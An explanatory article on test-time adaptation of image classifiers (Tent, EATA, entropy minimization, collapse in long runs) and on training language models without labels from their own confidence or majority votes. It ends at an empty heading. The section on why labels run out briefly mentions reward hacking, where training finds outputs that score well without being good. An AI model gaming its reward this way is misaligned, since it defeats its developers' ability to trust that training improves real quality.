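# Lessons from test-time adaptation in vision for training language models without labels

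## The question and the terms it needs

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained machine-learning model on the data it has to handle next, without the right answers for that data. It developed in computer vision, where a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) often makes more mistakes when images differ from those in its training set. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models, the kind behind chatbots, on similar principles, rewarding a model for confidence, for agreement with the majority of its own answers, or for consistency when a question is reworded. Researchers have not yet settled how much of the experience with images applies to language models.

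A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as the word "dog" for a photograph of a dog or the final number for an arithmetic problem. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the label more probable. Training without labels also adjusts the parameters, but it takes its target from the model's own outputs. When the model is wrong about a question, the target is wrong too, so this can work only if the outputs contain some information about which answers are right.

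### Why labels run out

In vision, the motive is practical. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) define a strict form of the setting, fully test-time adaptation, in which the adapting program has the model's parameters and the new images but no labels or original training data. They argue that users are often in this position. A model may encounter unexpected weather or a failing sensor and have to keep making predictions before anyone has collected and labeled examples. The model's developer may also have withheld the training data for privacy or profit.

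Interest in training language models without labels comes from how hard or expensive it can be to check their answers. The most reliable way to improve a model's reasoning is to reward answers that a program can verify, by comparing them with a reference solution in mathematics or by running the code in programming. A reward computed from the known correct answer is called a gold reward. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, note that relying on verification limits training to existing labelled data or to domains with an automatic checker. Elsewhere, developers can pay people to say which of two answers they prefer, but Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, describe these preference labels as expensive and prone to reward hacking, in which training finds outputs that score well without being good.

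There is also a longer-range argument for training without labels. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect reliable answers to become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, make the same point about models that grow stronger than their supervisors. The argument is reasonable but difficult to test, because an experimenter needs the correct answers to find out whether label-free training helped. Experiments therefore generally use questions with known answers and hide those answers during training. Their results are most informative about subjects in which a checker already exists.

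Some language-model experiments are test-time adaptation in the strict sense because they train on the test questions themselves, with the answers withheld. Others train on a large separate pool of unlabeled questions and then measure accuracy on different questions, which is a harder test of the method because the gains have to transfer.

### Entropy and pseudo-labels

An image classifier outputs a probability for each category. In this literature, "confidence" means how concentrated those probabilities are. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, the negative sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. Lower entropy means higher confidence.

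H = −Σ p log p

Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training sharpens the probabilities to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the entropy drops to 0.39. An even split among three options would give the maximum, 1.10, and complete certainty would give zero. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.39 whether the top option is right or wrong. The method therefore needs no labels, but it can also make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

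Entropy minimization means changing the parameters so that this number goes down. This generally puts more probability on the outputs that already have the most. If training could change the model's raw scores for the three options freely, a small step would raise the score of every option whose probability exceeds e to the power −H and lower the rest. In the example that threshold is 0.45, so the first option rises and the other two fall. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.39, so the first two options rise and the third falls.

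A pseudo-label is the model's own answer, used as if it were the correct label. Pseudo-labeling serves the same purpose as entropy minimization, but more crudely. The classic recipe, which Wang and colleagues use as a baseline, keeps only the predictions above some confidence threshold and trains on them as labels in the ordinary supervised way. When one option clearly leads, this pushes the model in nearly the same direction as entropy minimization, but when two options tie, it has to raise the probability of one and lower that of the other.

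Both rely on the assumption that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be correct when it is confident, which Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state for language models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They add that the assumption suits some tasks poorly, such as questions about human values, where confidence is not a reliable guide to quality. According to He and colleagues, the idea goes back to an older principle in machine learning called low-density separation, which holds that a classifier's boundaries between categories should run through regions with few examples. An example with evenly split probabilities is close to a boundary, so lowering its entropy moves the boundary away from it.

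Wang and colleagues point out that minimizing entropy on a single image can be solved trivially by putting all the probability on the most probable category. To guard against this, they minimize entropy over a batch of images, using parameters that all the images share. This makes the shortcut harder but doesn't rule it out, because a classifier that assigns every image to the same category with full probability also has zero entropy.

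A language model's output has more than one kind of entropy. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Agarwal and colleagues estimate entropy either by adding up the entropies of these steps or from the log-probability of whole sampled texts. Both differ from the entropy of the final answer. For example, if a model reaches the same number through twenty differently worded derivations, the entropy over texts is high but the entropy over answers is zero.

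### How reinforcement learning updates a language model

Gradient descent can reduce next-token entropy directly, but it can't directly increase agreement between finished answers, because the answers must be sampled before they can be compared and sampling isn't differentiable. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating each answer's score as a fixed number and using it to raise or lower the probability of producing that answer again. Most of the recent experiments use a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant.

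One update begins with a batch of questions. For each question the current model writes a group of answers, say eight, with some randomness, so that they differ. A reward function scores every answer, often with 1 or 0. The program then subtracts the group's average score from each individual score, and the difference is the answer's advantage. Suppose three of the eight answers earn 1 and five earn 0. The average is 0.375, so the three have an advantage of +0.625 and the five an advantage of −0.375. Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, here 0.48, which turns these into +1.29 and −0.77. Finally the program changes the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less so, in proportion to the advantage. In the notation of Wilson and colleagues, the contribution of one question is

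g = Σ A ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the question, y a sampled answer, π(y | x) the probability that the model produces it, A its advantage, and ∇ the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The program adds up the contributions of all the questions in the batch and makes a single change to the shared parameters. The full version that Rahman and colleagues use has two brakes as well: a limit on how much credit an answer can earn once its probability has moved away from its value at sampling time, and a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

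*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage compares each answer only with the others sampled for the same question, which is why practitioners often run GRPO with many samples per question. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each candidate question before training and kept only the questions that the model solved between one and fifteen times.

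The arithmetic is the same wherever the scores come from. With a gold reward they come from the reference answer, with a confidence reward from the model's own probabilities, and with a majority-vote reward from a pseudo-label. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this pseudo-label as the most frequent answer in the group, used in place of the correct one. If the five answers that earned 0 above all gave the same wrong number, a majority-vote reward would reverse the signs and make that wrong answer more likely.

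### Corruption and natural shift

Vision researchers sort the differences between training and test images into two broad classes. One is synthetic corruption, a programmed change to an image that leaves its content the same. The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied fifteen algorithms, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled set with 1,000 categories. The algorithms add kinds of noise and blur, draw snow, frost or fog over the scene, or degrade the file through pixelation and compression. The original labels stay valid, because a dog behind computed fog is still a dog, and every corrupted picture has a clean original.

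A natural shift is a difference between training and test data that arises in the world, such as new cameras, places or artistic styles. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) counts a shift as natural only if the images are unmodified. Its examples include ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set collected by repeating the original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. No formula describes these differences, which may involve lighting, composition and type of object all at once, and there is no clean original to compare with. If a program repaints a photograph of an animal in a painter's style, the result counts as synthetic, while a real painting of the same animal counts as natural.

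Training a classifier to be more confident on unlabeled test images helps a good deal when the images have synthetic corruptions, but much less under natural distribution shifts. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also reports this contrast for CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Do language models that train on their own confidence or agreement show a similar divide, where training fixes some errors but leaves others alone or makes them permanent?

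### Expression failure and competence failure

Asking this of language models requires a counterpart to the two kinds of shift. The proposed counterpart sorts errors instead of inputs. A literal translation is of limited use because label-free training mostly deals with errors on ordinary, clean questions, whereas the nearest textual equivalent of fog is a change to a question that leaves its answer the same. Golsefid (2026) built graded changes of this sort in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, including paraphrase, input noise and irrelevant context.

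An expression failure is an error a model makes despite having the needed ability, for example because of bad formatting or unstable sampling. A competence failure is an error it makes because it lacks the knowledge or skill the question needs. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's contrast between competence and performance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies that contrast to language models. In its account, competence is the internal capability for a task, performance is the observable display of that capability, and extra task demands or computational limits can make the two differ.

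*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), for example, compares models that had to reply with only a number. OLMoE-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, failed mainly by adding text around the number. Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, kept to the format, and its failures were wrong numbers. The study classes the first failure as a behavioural deficit and the second as a capability limit. This classification is reliable only if the number inside the extra text is also checked, since it may be wrong too.

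A parallel is plausible because useful knowledge survives both corruption and expression failure. A classifier shown a foggy picture still has what it learned about dogs, and a language model that formats its reply badly may still be able to do the sum. Training for confidence might then need only to bring out that knowledge. With a competence failure, or a kind of picture that the classifier never learned to recognise, there may be nothing correct to bring out.

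The three-option example shows where this reasoning can go wrong. If the correct option has probability 0.7, sharpening raises the accuracy of a single random sample from 70% to 90%. If the correct option has probability 0.2, the same sharpening lowers accuracy from 20% to 7%. Yet a model that finds the right answer once in five attempts has some ability, and one could fairly call its errors unstable sampling. So whether confidence training repairs an expression failure depends on whether the right answer is already the most probable one.

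The pairing of corruption with expression failure, and of natural shift with competence failure, is an analogy that still has to be tested. One weak point is that anyone can see that an image is foggy without consulting the classifier, but whether a model has an ability is hidden. If one counts every error that label-free training fixes as an expression failure, the analogy is true by definition and predicts nothing. A fair test therefore has to sort the errors before training, by some other means. One can extract the answer from a badly formatted reply and check it, sample many replies and count how often the right answer appears, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to alternative completions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that could not answer in the format of a false-belief test (a test of whether one grasps that someone else is mistaken), but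 that may still show the competence in those probabilities.

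## Entropy minimization on images: corruptions, natural shifts and long runs

Most methods that adapt an image classifier using its own confidence build on Tent ("test entropy"), which Wang and colleagues published in 2020. Grandvalet and Bengio had shown in 2004 that an entropy term could help a classifier learn from a mix of labelled and unlabelled examples. Tent adapts an already trained classifier without labels, and its only loss is the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the test images.

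Wang and colleagues chose entropy because of two patterns on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same fifteen corruptions as ImageNet-C to a standard set of small images in 100 categories. Predictions with low entropy were wrong less often than those with high entropy, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and the supervised loss (the penalty for giving the correct category a low probability). Entropy, which can be computed without labels, therefore gave some information about whether predictions were correct and how much the images differed from the training data.

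Neither pattern guarantees that lowering entropy will lower error. Wang and colleagues checked this on all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. Entropy and loss both fell after adaptation in most of them, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so the size of the drop in entropy predicted the size of the improvement poorly.

### How Tent adapts a network

Tent changes only the network's normalization layers. A convolutional network, the type that Wang and colleagues mostly used, passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that record how strongly some pattern, such as an edge in a certain direction, appears at each place in the image. A batch normalization layer standardizes the numbers x in each channel and then applies a learned scale and shift:

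x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γ x̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, γ is the scale and β is the shift. Normally, the network uses the μ and σ stored during training, which fit poorly when the images change. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and noise raises these to 5 and 2. With the stored statistics, a value of 7 becomes (7 − 2)/1 = 5, far outside the range that later layers received in training. With the statistics of the noisy images, it becomes (7 − 5)/2 = 1, the same result as a value of 3 on a clean image. This correction, called test-time normalization, uses no labels and no loss.

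Tent adds a training step to it. Before it starts, the program freezes everything except the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, and discards the stored statistics. It then repeats four steps for each batch of images (64 at a time on ImageNet):

1. It passes the batch through the network, computing μ and σ for every channel from the batch itself.
2. It records the network's predictions for these images.
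3. It computes the entropy of the predictions and finds how a small change in each γ and β would alter it.
4. It moves every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.

Because the update comes after the prediction, each batch benefits only from updates on earlier batches. An offline version adapts on the whole test set before classifying it again. This lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 44.0% to 42.3%.

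Wang and colleagues updated only the scales and shifts because, without the training data, the parameters are the only record of what the network learned, and changing them freely could destroy it. In their tests on corrupted images, updating all the parameters never beat the unadapted classifier, and updating only the last layer helped at first and then did harm. But the restriction can also limit the improvement. On VisDA-C, where a classifier trained on rendered 3D models must recognise real objects, Tent cut the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, while updating every layer except the last cut it to 39.6%.

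### Corruption gains beside natural-shift gains

Tent's 44.0% error on ImageNet-C was the lowest reported at the time. The best competing methods had changed the original training instead, for example by adding adversarial noise to the images, which gave 50.2%. Test-time normalization alone reached 49.9%, so re-estimating a few statistics did about as well as training with adversarial noise.

Wang and colleagues write that Tent did not improve accuracy on two natural shifts, ImageNetV2 and its CIFAR-10 counterpart, CIFAR 10.1. Classifiers make more errors on both than on the original test sets. These tests are the closest match to the corruption experiments, because the categories are the same and only the kind of shift differs, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for them.

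*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives results for both kinds of shift. It compares thirteen methods on three sets of corrupted images, all at the highest severity, and on two sets whose images differ in style. Office-Home has 65 categories of everyday objects, shown as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. DomainNet126 has 126 categories, shown as clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. For these two sets, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on one style, tested it on another, and averaged the results over twelve such pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

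| Test images | Kind of shift | No adaptation | Normalization only | Tent, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 18.2 | 31.7 | 44.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 56.5 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 53.6 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Office-Home | Natural | 59.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| DomainNet126 | Natural | 56.7 | 59.0 | 58.4 |

Each row uses a single classifier, but the classifiers differ between rows, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than those within a row. Even so, Tent gained far more on the corrupted sets (27, 25 and 16 points) than on the natural ones (3 and 2 points). Room for improvement cannot explain this difference, because the two CIFAR classifiers started at about the same accuracy as those for Office-Home and DomainNet126. Yu and colleagues also tuned each method on one task from each dataset, which a user without labels could not do, so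 all of these gains may be slightly overstated.

Normalization provides much of Tent's gain on corrupted images: half on ImageNet-C, two thirds on CIFAR-100-C and nine tenths on CIFAR-10-C. The rest comes from minimizing entropy. These shares depend on the batch being large enough to give reliable statistics. Yu and colleagues blended the statistics of the test images with the stored ones and reached 33.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C with batches of 64 images, but only 24.1% with one image at a time.

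Entropy minimization seems to do something other than undo the corruption. Wang and colleagues compared a network's features on noisy images with its features on the clean originals. Normalization brought the two closer. Tent moved the noisy features further from the clean ones, but closer to those of a network adapted with the correct labels.

Later methods further raised accuracy on corrupted images but did less for natural shifts. EATA (2022) skips images with very uncertain predictions and discourages the parameters from moving far from their original values. In a single pass it reached 48.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 43.8% for Tent, but it gained only 0.9 points on Office-Home and 4.2 on DomainNet126. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* reported the same contrast in 2026, so it is not limited to the batch-normalized networks of that period.

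### Why natural shifts gain less

Yu and colleagues offer the leading explanation. A corruption such as noise or fog changes every image in a similar way and shifts the mean and variance of many channels. In the natural sets, according to Yu and colleagues, these normalization statistics change little, so re-estimating them corrects little, and methods that build on normalization have the same weakness. One result in their benchmark that fits this explanation is that T3A, which leaves the normalization layers alone and adjusts only the final classifier, was the best of the methods that adapt as images arrive on both natural sets, at 63.8% and 61.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 37.7%.

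Yu and colleagues present this as a probable cause and acknowledge that their conclusions rest on observation without theoretical analysis. Their results with a Vision Transformer give a reason to doubt that it is the full explanation. Transformers, which language models also use, normalize each input separately and store no statistics from training, so there is nothing to re-estimate. Yet when Yu and colleagues let Tent adjust the scales and shifts in the transformer's normalization layers, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 31.6% to 51.1%, and EATA took it to 64.8%. Entropy minimization can therefore improve accuracy substantially without re-estimating batch statistics, so it remains unclear why it gains so little on natural shifts. Testing the same transformer on Office-Home and DomainNet126 would help answer this, but the benchmark includes it only on ImageNet-C.

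A second reason for doubt is that unlabeled natural images do contain usable information. Methods that go through the whole test set many times, and change far more of the network, gained much more than Tent. The best accuracy on Office-Home was 69.6%, a gain of about 10 points, from NRC, which encourages images with similar features to share a category. The best on DomainNet126 was 69.2%, a gain of about 12 points, from AdaContrast, which also trains the network to give altered copies of one image similar features. So the small gains on natural shifts in the table are partly due to the limits of Tent and its relatives. But the same two methods did badly on ImageNet-C (32.1% for NRC and 27.5% for AdaContrast), and Yu and colleagues found no method that did well on both kinds of shift.

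Tent's results on natural shifts also vary widely. Its 10.5-point gain on VisDA-C, where the test images show real scenes, is far larger than its gains on Office-Home and DomainNet126. Wang and colleagues took a classifier trained on photographed house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits, and Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass. When they trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

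Whether Tent works probably depends on how a classifier's errors arise, not just on how accurate it is at the start. Tent raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 26 points from a start of 18.2%, but failed in the digit test, where the classifier started at 28.7%. Heavy noise distorts the features of a network that can already separate the categories, whereas a network trained only on plain handwritten digits may never have learned features that separate house numbers from their cluttered backgrounds. This matches the proposed division between expression and competence failures, but no experiment here tests it directly.

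### Adapting only on mistakes

The original argument for Tent was that confident predictions are mostly right, so making the classifier more confident should mostly strengthen correct answers. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Tent needs those correct answers to work.

They split ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at the third of five severity levels into an adaptation set and a holdout set. Using the labels, they then made seven reduced copies of the adaptation set, each leaving out the images whose true category was among the classifier's top k initial guesses, for k = 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the holdout set every ten steps.

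Entropy minimization on all the images raised holdout accuracy by 12.38 points. When Press and colleagues removed the images that the classifier initially got right, accuracy still rose by 10.50 points, and when they removed every image whose true category was among the classifier's top ten predictions, it rose by 7.88 points. The images that the classifier initially got right made up 45% of the set and were the ones on which it was most confident, with an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the full set. Removing images by entropy instead of correctness gave similar results.

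Every pseudo-label in the first reduced copy was wrong at the start, yet training on them kept 85% of the gain. One reason is that Tent changes parameters that all images share. The holdout images carry the same noise as the adaptation images, so an adjustment that makes noisy images easier to separate can also help the model classify images it never trained on.

Entropy minimization can also reinforce answers other than the top one. As the three-option example showed, a small step raises every option whose probability exceeds e to the power −H. The averages above imply an entropy of about 3.65 for the images left in the first reduced copy, which puts the threshold near 2.6%. On many of these images the true category probably ranked second or third with more probability than that, so it would rise along with the wrong top answer. This explanation is weaker once the images with the true category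 in the top ten are removed, because the true category's probability is then at most one in eleven and usually much less.

Press and colleagues excluded the images that the classifier got right at first, but it presumably learned to classify some of the remaining ones correctly as it adapted, so later steps may not have trained only on wrong answers. The experiment also covers only one type of noise at one severity, so it does not show whether wrong predictions would be equally harmless under a natural shift, where the errors may have no common cause that a shared adjustment could correct.

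### Early gains and late losses

Press and colleagues looked for an explanation of the gain other than correct pseudo-labels. They examined the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image in a network just before its final classifying layer. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, for up to 50,000 steps on ImageNet-C and two other collections of synthetic corruptions. Accuracy rose at first, then began to fall at a different step for each set of images.

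They tracked two quantities through both phases. To keep the analysis manageable, they used 16 broad categories that cover about a fifth of the images and sorted the embeddings into 16 groups with a standard clustering algorithm.

The Silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. For one embedding, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart. In more than 98% of cases, the score rose both in the phase when accuracy rose and in the phase when it fell. During the first phase, larger increases in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70).

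The phases differed in their Shift distance. To measure it, Press and colleagues computed the average embedding of each category on ordinary ImageNet images, paired each group of test embeddings with one of these averages so that the total distance was as small as possible, and took the mean distance over the pairs. While accuracy was rising, the Shift distance barely changed and sometimes shrank. In the second phase it grew, and accuracy fell more the further the embeddings moved, with a correlation of −0.79 between the changes in distance and accuracy.

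Entropy minimization thus keeps making the groups tighter, whether or not they are still in the right place. Most test-time methods leave the final layer unchanged, so the boundaries between categories stay where the original training put them. A tight group of dog pictures is easy to classify while it stays near the dog region, but if it drifts into another region, the model misclassifies the whole group with high confidence.

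Press and colleagues relate this to the Expectation-Maximization algorithm, an older clustering method that alternates between assigning points to groups and recomputing the groups from their points. In Tent, the predictions serve as the assignments, and the parameter update pulls each image towards its assigned group. The original training supplies good starting positions. In a small simulation with artificial data, groups that started near the right centres settled there. When the centres started slightly off, the grouping looked good at first but later mixed points from different classes. Tent has the added difficulty that each update also changes the embeddings, so the points keep moving while they are being grouped.

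The evidence for the two phases is a correlation across synthetic datasets. Press and colleagues also defined the phases by whether accuracy went up or down, so the −0.79 correlation describes accuracy losses that had already begun and doesn't predict when they will begin. The Shift distance requires images from the original distribution, which a user in the strict test-time setting doesn't have.

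Accuracy losses in long runs are common outside this experiment too. In 2023, Press, Schneider and colleagues found that nearly every test-time method they ran for long enough lost accuracy, and that entropy minimization could fall to the level of random guessing. They call this collapse. The exception was EATA, which restrains parameter changes. Yu and colleagues saw fast collapses with the Vision Transformer. Without adaptation, it correctly classified 15.8% of the images with added snow. One pass of Tent raised this to 18.7%, and ten passes lowered it to 0.9%. On frost, accuracy went from 26.6% to 20.0% and then to 0.5%. Over the same ten passes, accuracy on each of the other thirteen corruptions kept rising, so the average over all fifteen rose from 51.1% to 53.2% despite both collapses.

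Adaptation stops helping sooner when conditions change. When Yu and colleagues varied the corruption type during a run without resetting the classifier, Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C with the ResNet-50 was 37.1%, compared with 43.8% when the classifier was reset before each corruption. EATA's accuracy was 47.8% without resets and 48.3% with them. The simplest remedy, which Press, Schneider and colleagues introduced as RDumb, is to restore the original parameters every 1,000 steps.

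How long a model can adapt before it loses accuracy also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, Tent lost no accuracy even after 100 million images.

### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

Without labels, one cannot directly measure a classifier's accuracy on new images. Press and colleagues used their clustering results to derive an estimate. When a classifier is accurate on a dataset, its embeddings are well separated from the start, so entropy minimization changes few predictions, whereas it changes many when the embeddings start out poorly grouped. Across the corrupted datasets, accuracy had a strong negative correlation with the number of changed predictions.

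The procedure, called Weighted Flips, records the classifier's predictions on 1,000 test images, adapts it for 1,000 steps with RDumb, and classifies the same images again. A label flip is an image whose predicted category has changed. (The "label" here is the classifier's own prediction.) Flips count for more when the classifier was confident to begin with:

WF = Σ 1[flip] · c

The sum runs over the 1,000 images, 1[flip] is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 otherwise, and c is the percentile of the image's initial confidence. A fitted curve turns the total into an estimated accuracy in percent:

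accuracy ≈ 0.00036 WF² − 0.32 WF + 75.66

If no prediction changes, the estimate is 75.7%. If 400 predictions change and those images have an average confidence percentile of 0.4 (on a 0-to-1 scale), WF is 160 and the estimate is 33.7%. If their average percentile is 0.6 instead, WF is 240 and the estimate is 19.6%.

Press and colleagues set the three numbers in the curve using labeled data from the ImageNet validation set and some corruptions they had set aside. The curve can then estimate accuracy on a new dataset without labels. On 23 datasets, including corruptions, changes of style and adversarial images, the estimates missed the true accuracy by 5.75 percentage points on average. The next best method, which compares the classifier's outputs on the new images with its outputs on familiar ones, missed by 8.17 points. Using the classifier's average confidence as the estimate missed by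 26.02 points.

Confidence can be a misleading signal. On a set of images altered to evade classifiers, average confidence overestimated accuracy by 99.9 points, so the classifier must have been almost completely certain and almost always wrong. The Weighted Flips estimate was off by 4.6 points on the same images, because the method measures whether adaptation changes the predictions and uses confidence only to weight those changes.

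The estimate is less dependable than its average error suggests. It missed by 21.6 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and by 18.1 on a set of objects from outside ImageNet's categories. On ImageNetV2 its error was 4.7 points, ten times that of an older method based on a confidence threshold. The curve fitted to the ResNet-50 also worked reasonably well for a Vision Transformer, with an average error of 6.6 points on ten datasets, and refitting it for the transformer reduced this to 4.2. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, only zero to five predictions flipped per dataset, and a refitted curve was still off by 16.6 points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 validation images. The estimate also applies only to a dataset as a whole. A flip doesn't show whether the old category, the new one or neither is right.

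## How well a language model's confidence predicts its correctness

An image classifier's confidence comes from a single list of category probabilities, but a language model produces a new list for every token, so its confidence has no single measure. Researchers mostly use four signals: token entropy, average log-probability, agreement among sampled answers, and the confidence the model states in words. How well each signal predicts correctness before the model is trained on it gives some idea of what that training could achieve.

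### How researchers compute the four signals

Token entropy measures how undecided the model was, on average, over the tokens it wrote. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, take the 20 most probable tokens at each position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy H_t in bits (with base-2 logarithms). They then average over the T tokens of the response:

H̄ = (1/T) Σ H_t

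Average log-probability looks only at the tokens that the model actually wrote:

L̄ = (1/T) Σ log p(y_t)

Here p(y_t) is the probability the model gave to token y_t after reading the question and its own earlier text. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at some position, the entropy there is 1.30 bits whichever token the model writes. The natural log-probability is −0.51 if it writes the first and −2.30 if it writes the third.

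Agreement is the fraction of K sampled responses to the same question that give the most common final answer. If 31 of 50 responses end in the same number, agreement is 0.62, even if their reasoning differs.

Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. In a related method called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The researcher then measures the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

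Two common metrics for such signals are AUROC and expected calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Expected calibration error groups answers of similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the fraction correct. For example, answers with a confidence of 0.9 that are right 60% of the time have a gap of 0.3. A model that gives every correct answer 0.99 and every incorrect one 0.98 has a perfect AUROC but, if it is often wrong, very poor calibration.

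### Agreement among samples

Agreement among a model's sampled answers became a popular way to choose one. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which randomly samples several worked solutions and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. It doesn't change the model's parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports typical gains of 5 to 20%.

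Voting works when the right answer is more common among a model's samples than any single wrong answer. The right answer can win with only 30% of the samples if the other 70% are spread over many different answers. Voting lowers accuracy when the model's mistakes converge on a wrong answer that is more common than the right one. With only two possible answers and a 60% chance that each sample is right, a vote of five samples is right 68% of the time. If that chance is 40%, the vote is right 32% of the time. With more samples, these figures approach 100% and zero.

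Voting over a model's samples often lowers expected accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal.

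Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured agreement as a confidence signal on a larger scale. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in all, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct was positive in all twelve comparisons, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally higher on AIME, where guesses rarely coincide. The results on GPQA were:

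| Model | Mean agreement | Majority correct | Rank correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often but were no more accurate than the middle model's. Its agreement was 0.8 or more on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not log the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini on 48 questions with fixed versions, and again found that the larger model had higher agreement but equal accuracy. Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's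 majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample was too small to estimate the size of the drop precisely.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also limit how well any signal can predict correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) calculates this limit for Gemma-3-12B, which got 38.6% on GPQA. If the model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest, K + (1 − K)/4 = 0.386, so K = 0.18. About 53% of its correct answers are then lucky guesses, which nothing in its output distinguishes from unlucky ones. This makes the best possible AUROC 0.735, so the 0.605 that agreement reached is less bad than it looks.

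Agreement predicts correctness much better on questions with free-form answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Althoubi measured an AUROC of 0.952 for agreement among eight samples from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and 0.918 with it on. The assumption behind training on agreement therefore holds quite well on mathematics of moderate difficulty and poorly on graduate science questions.

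### Token probabilities and stated confidence

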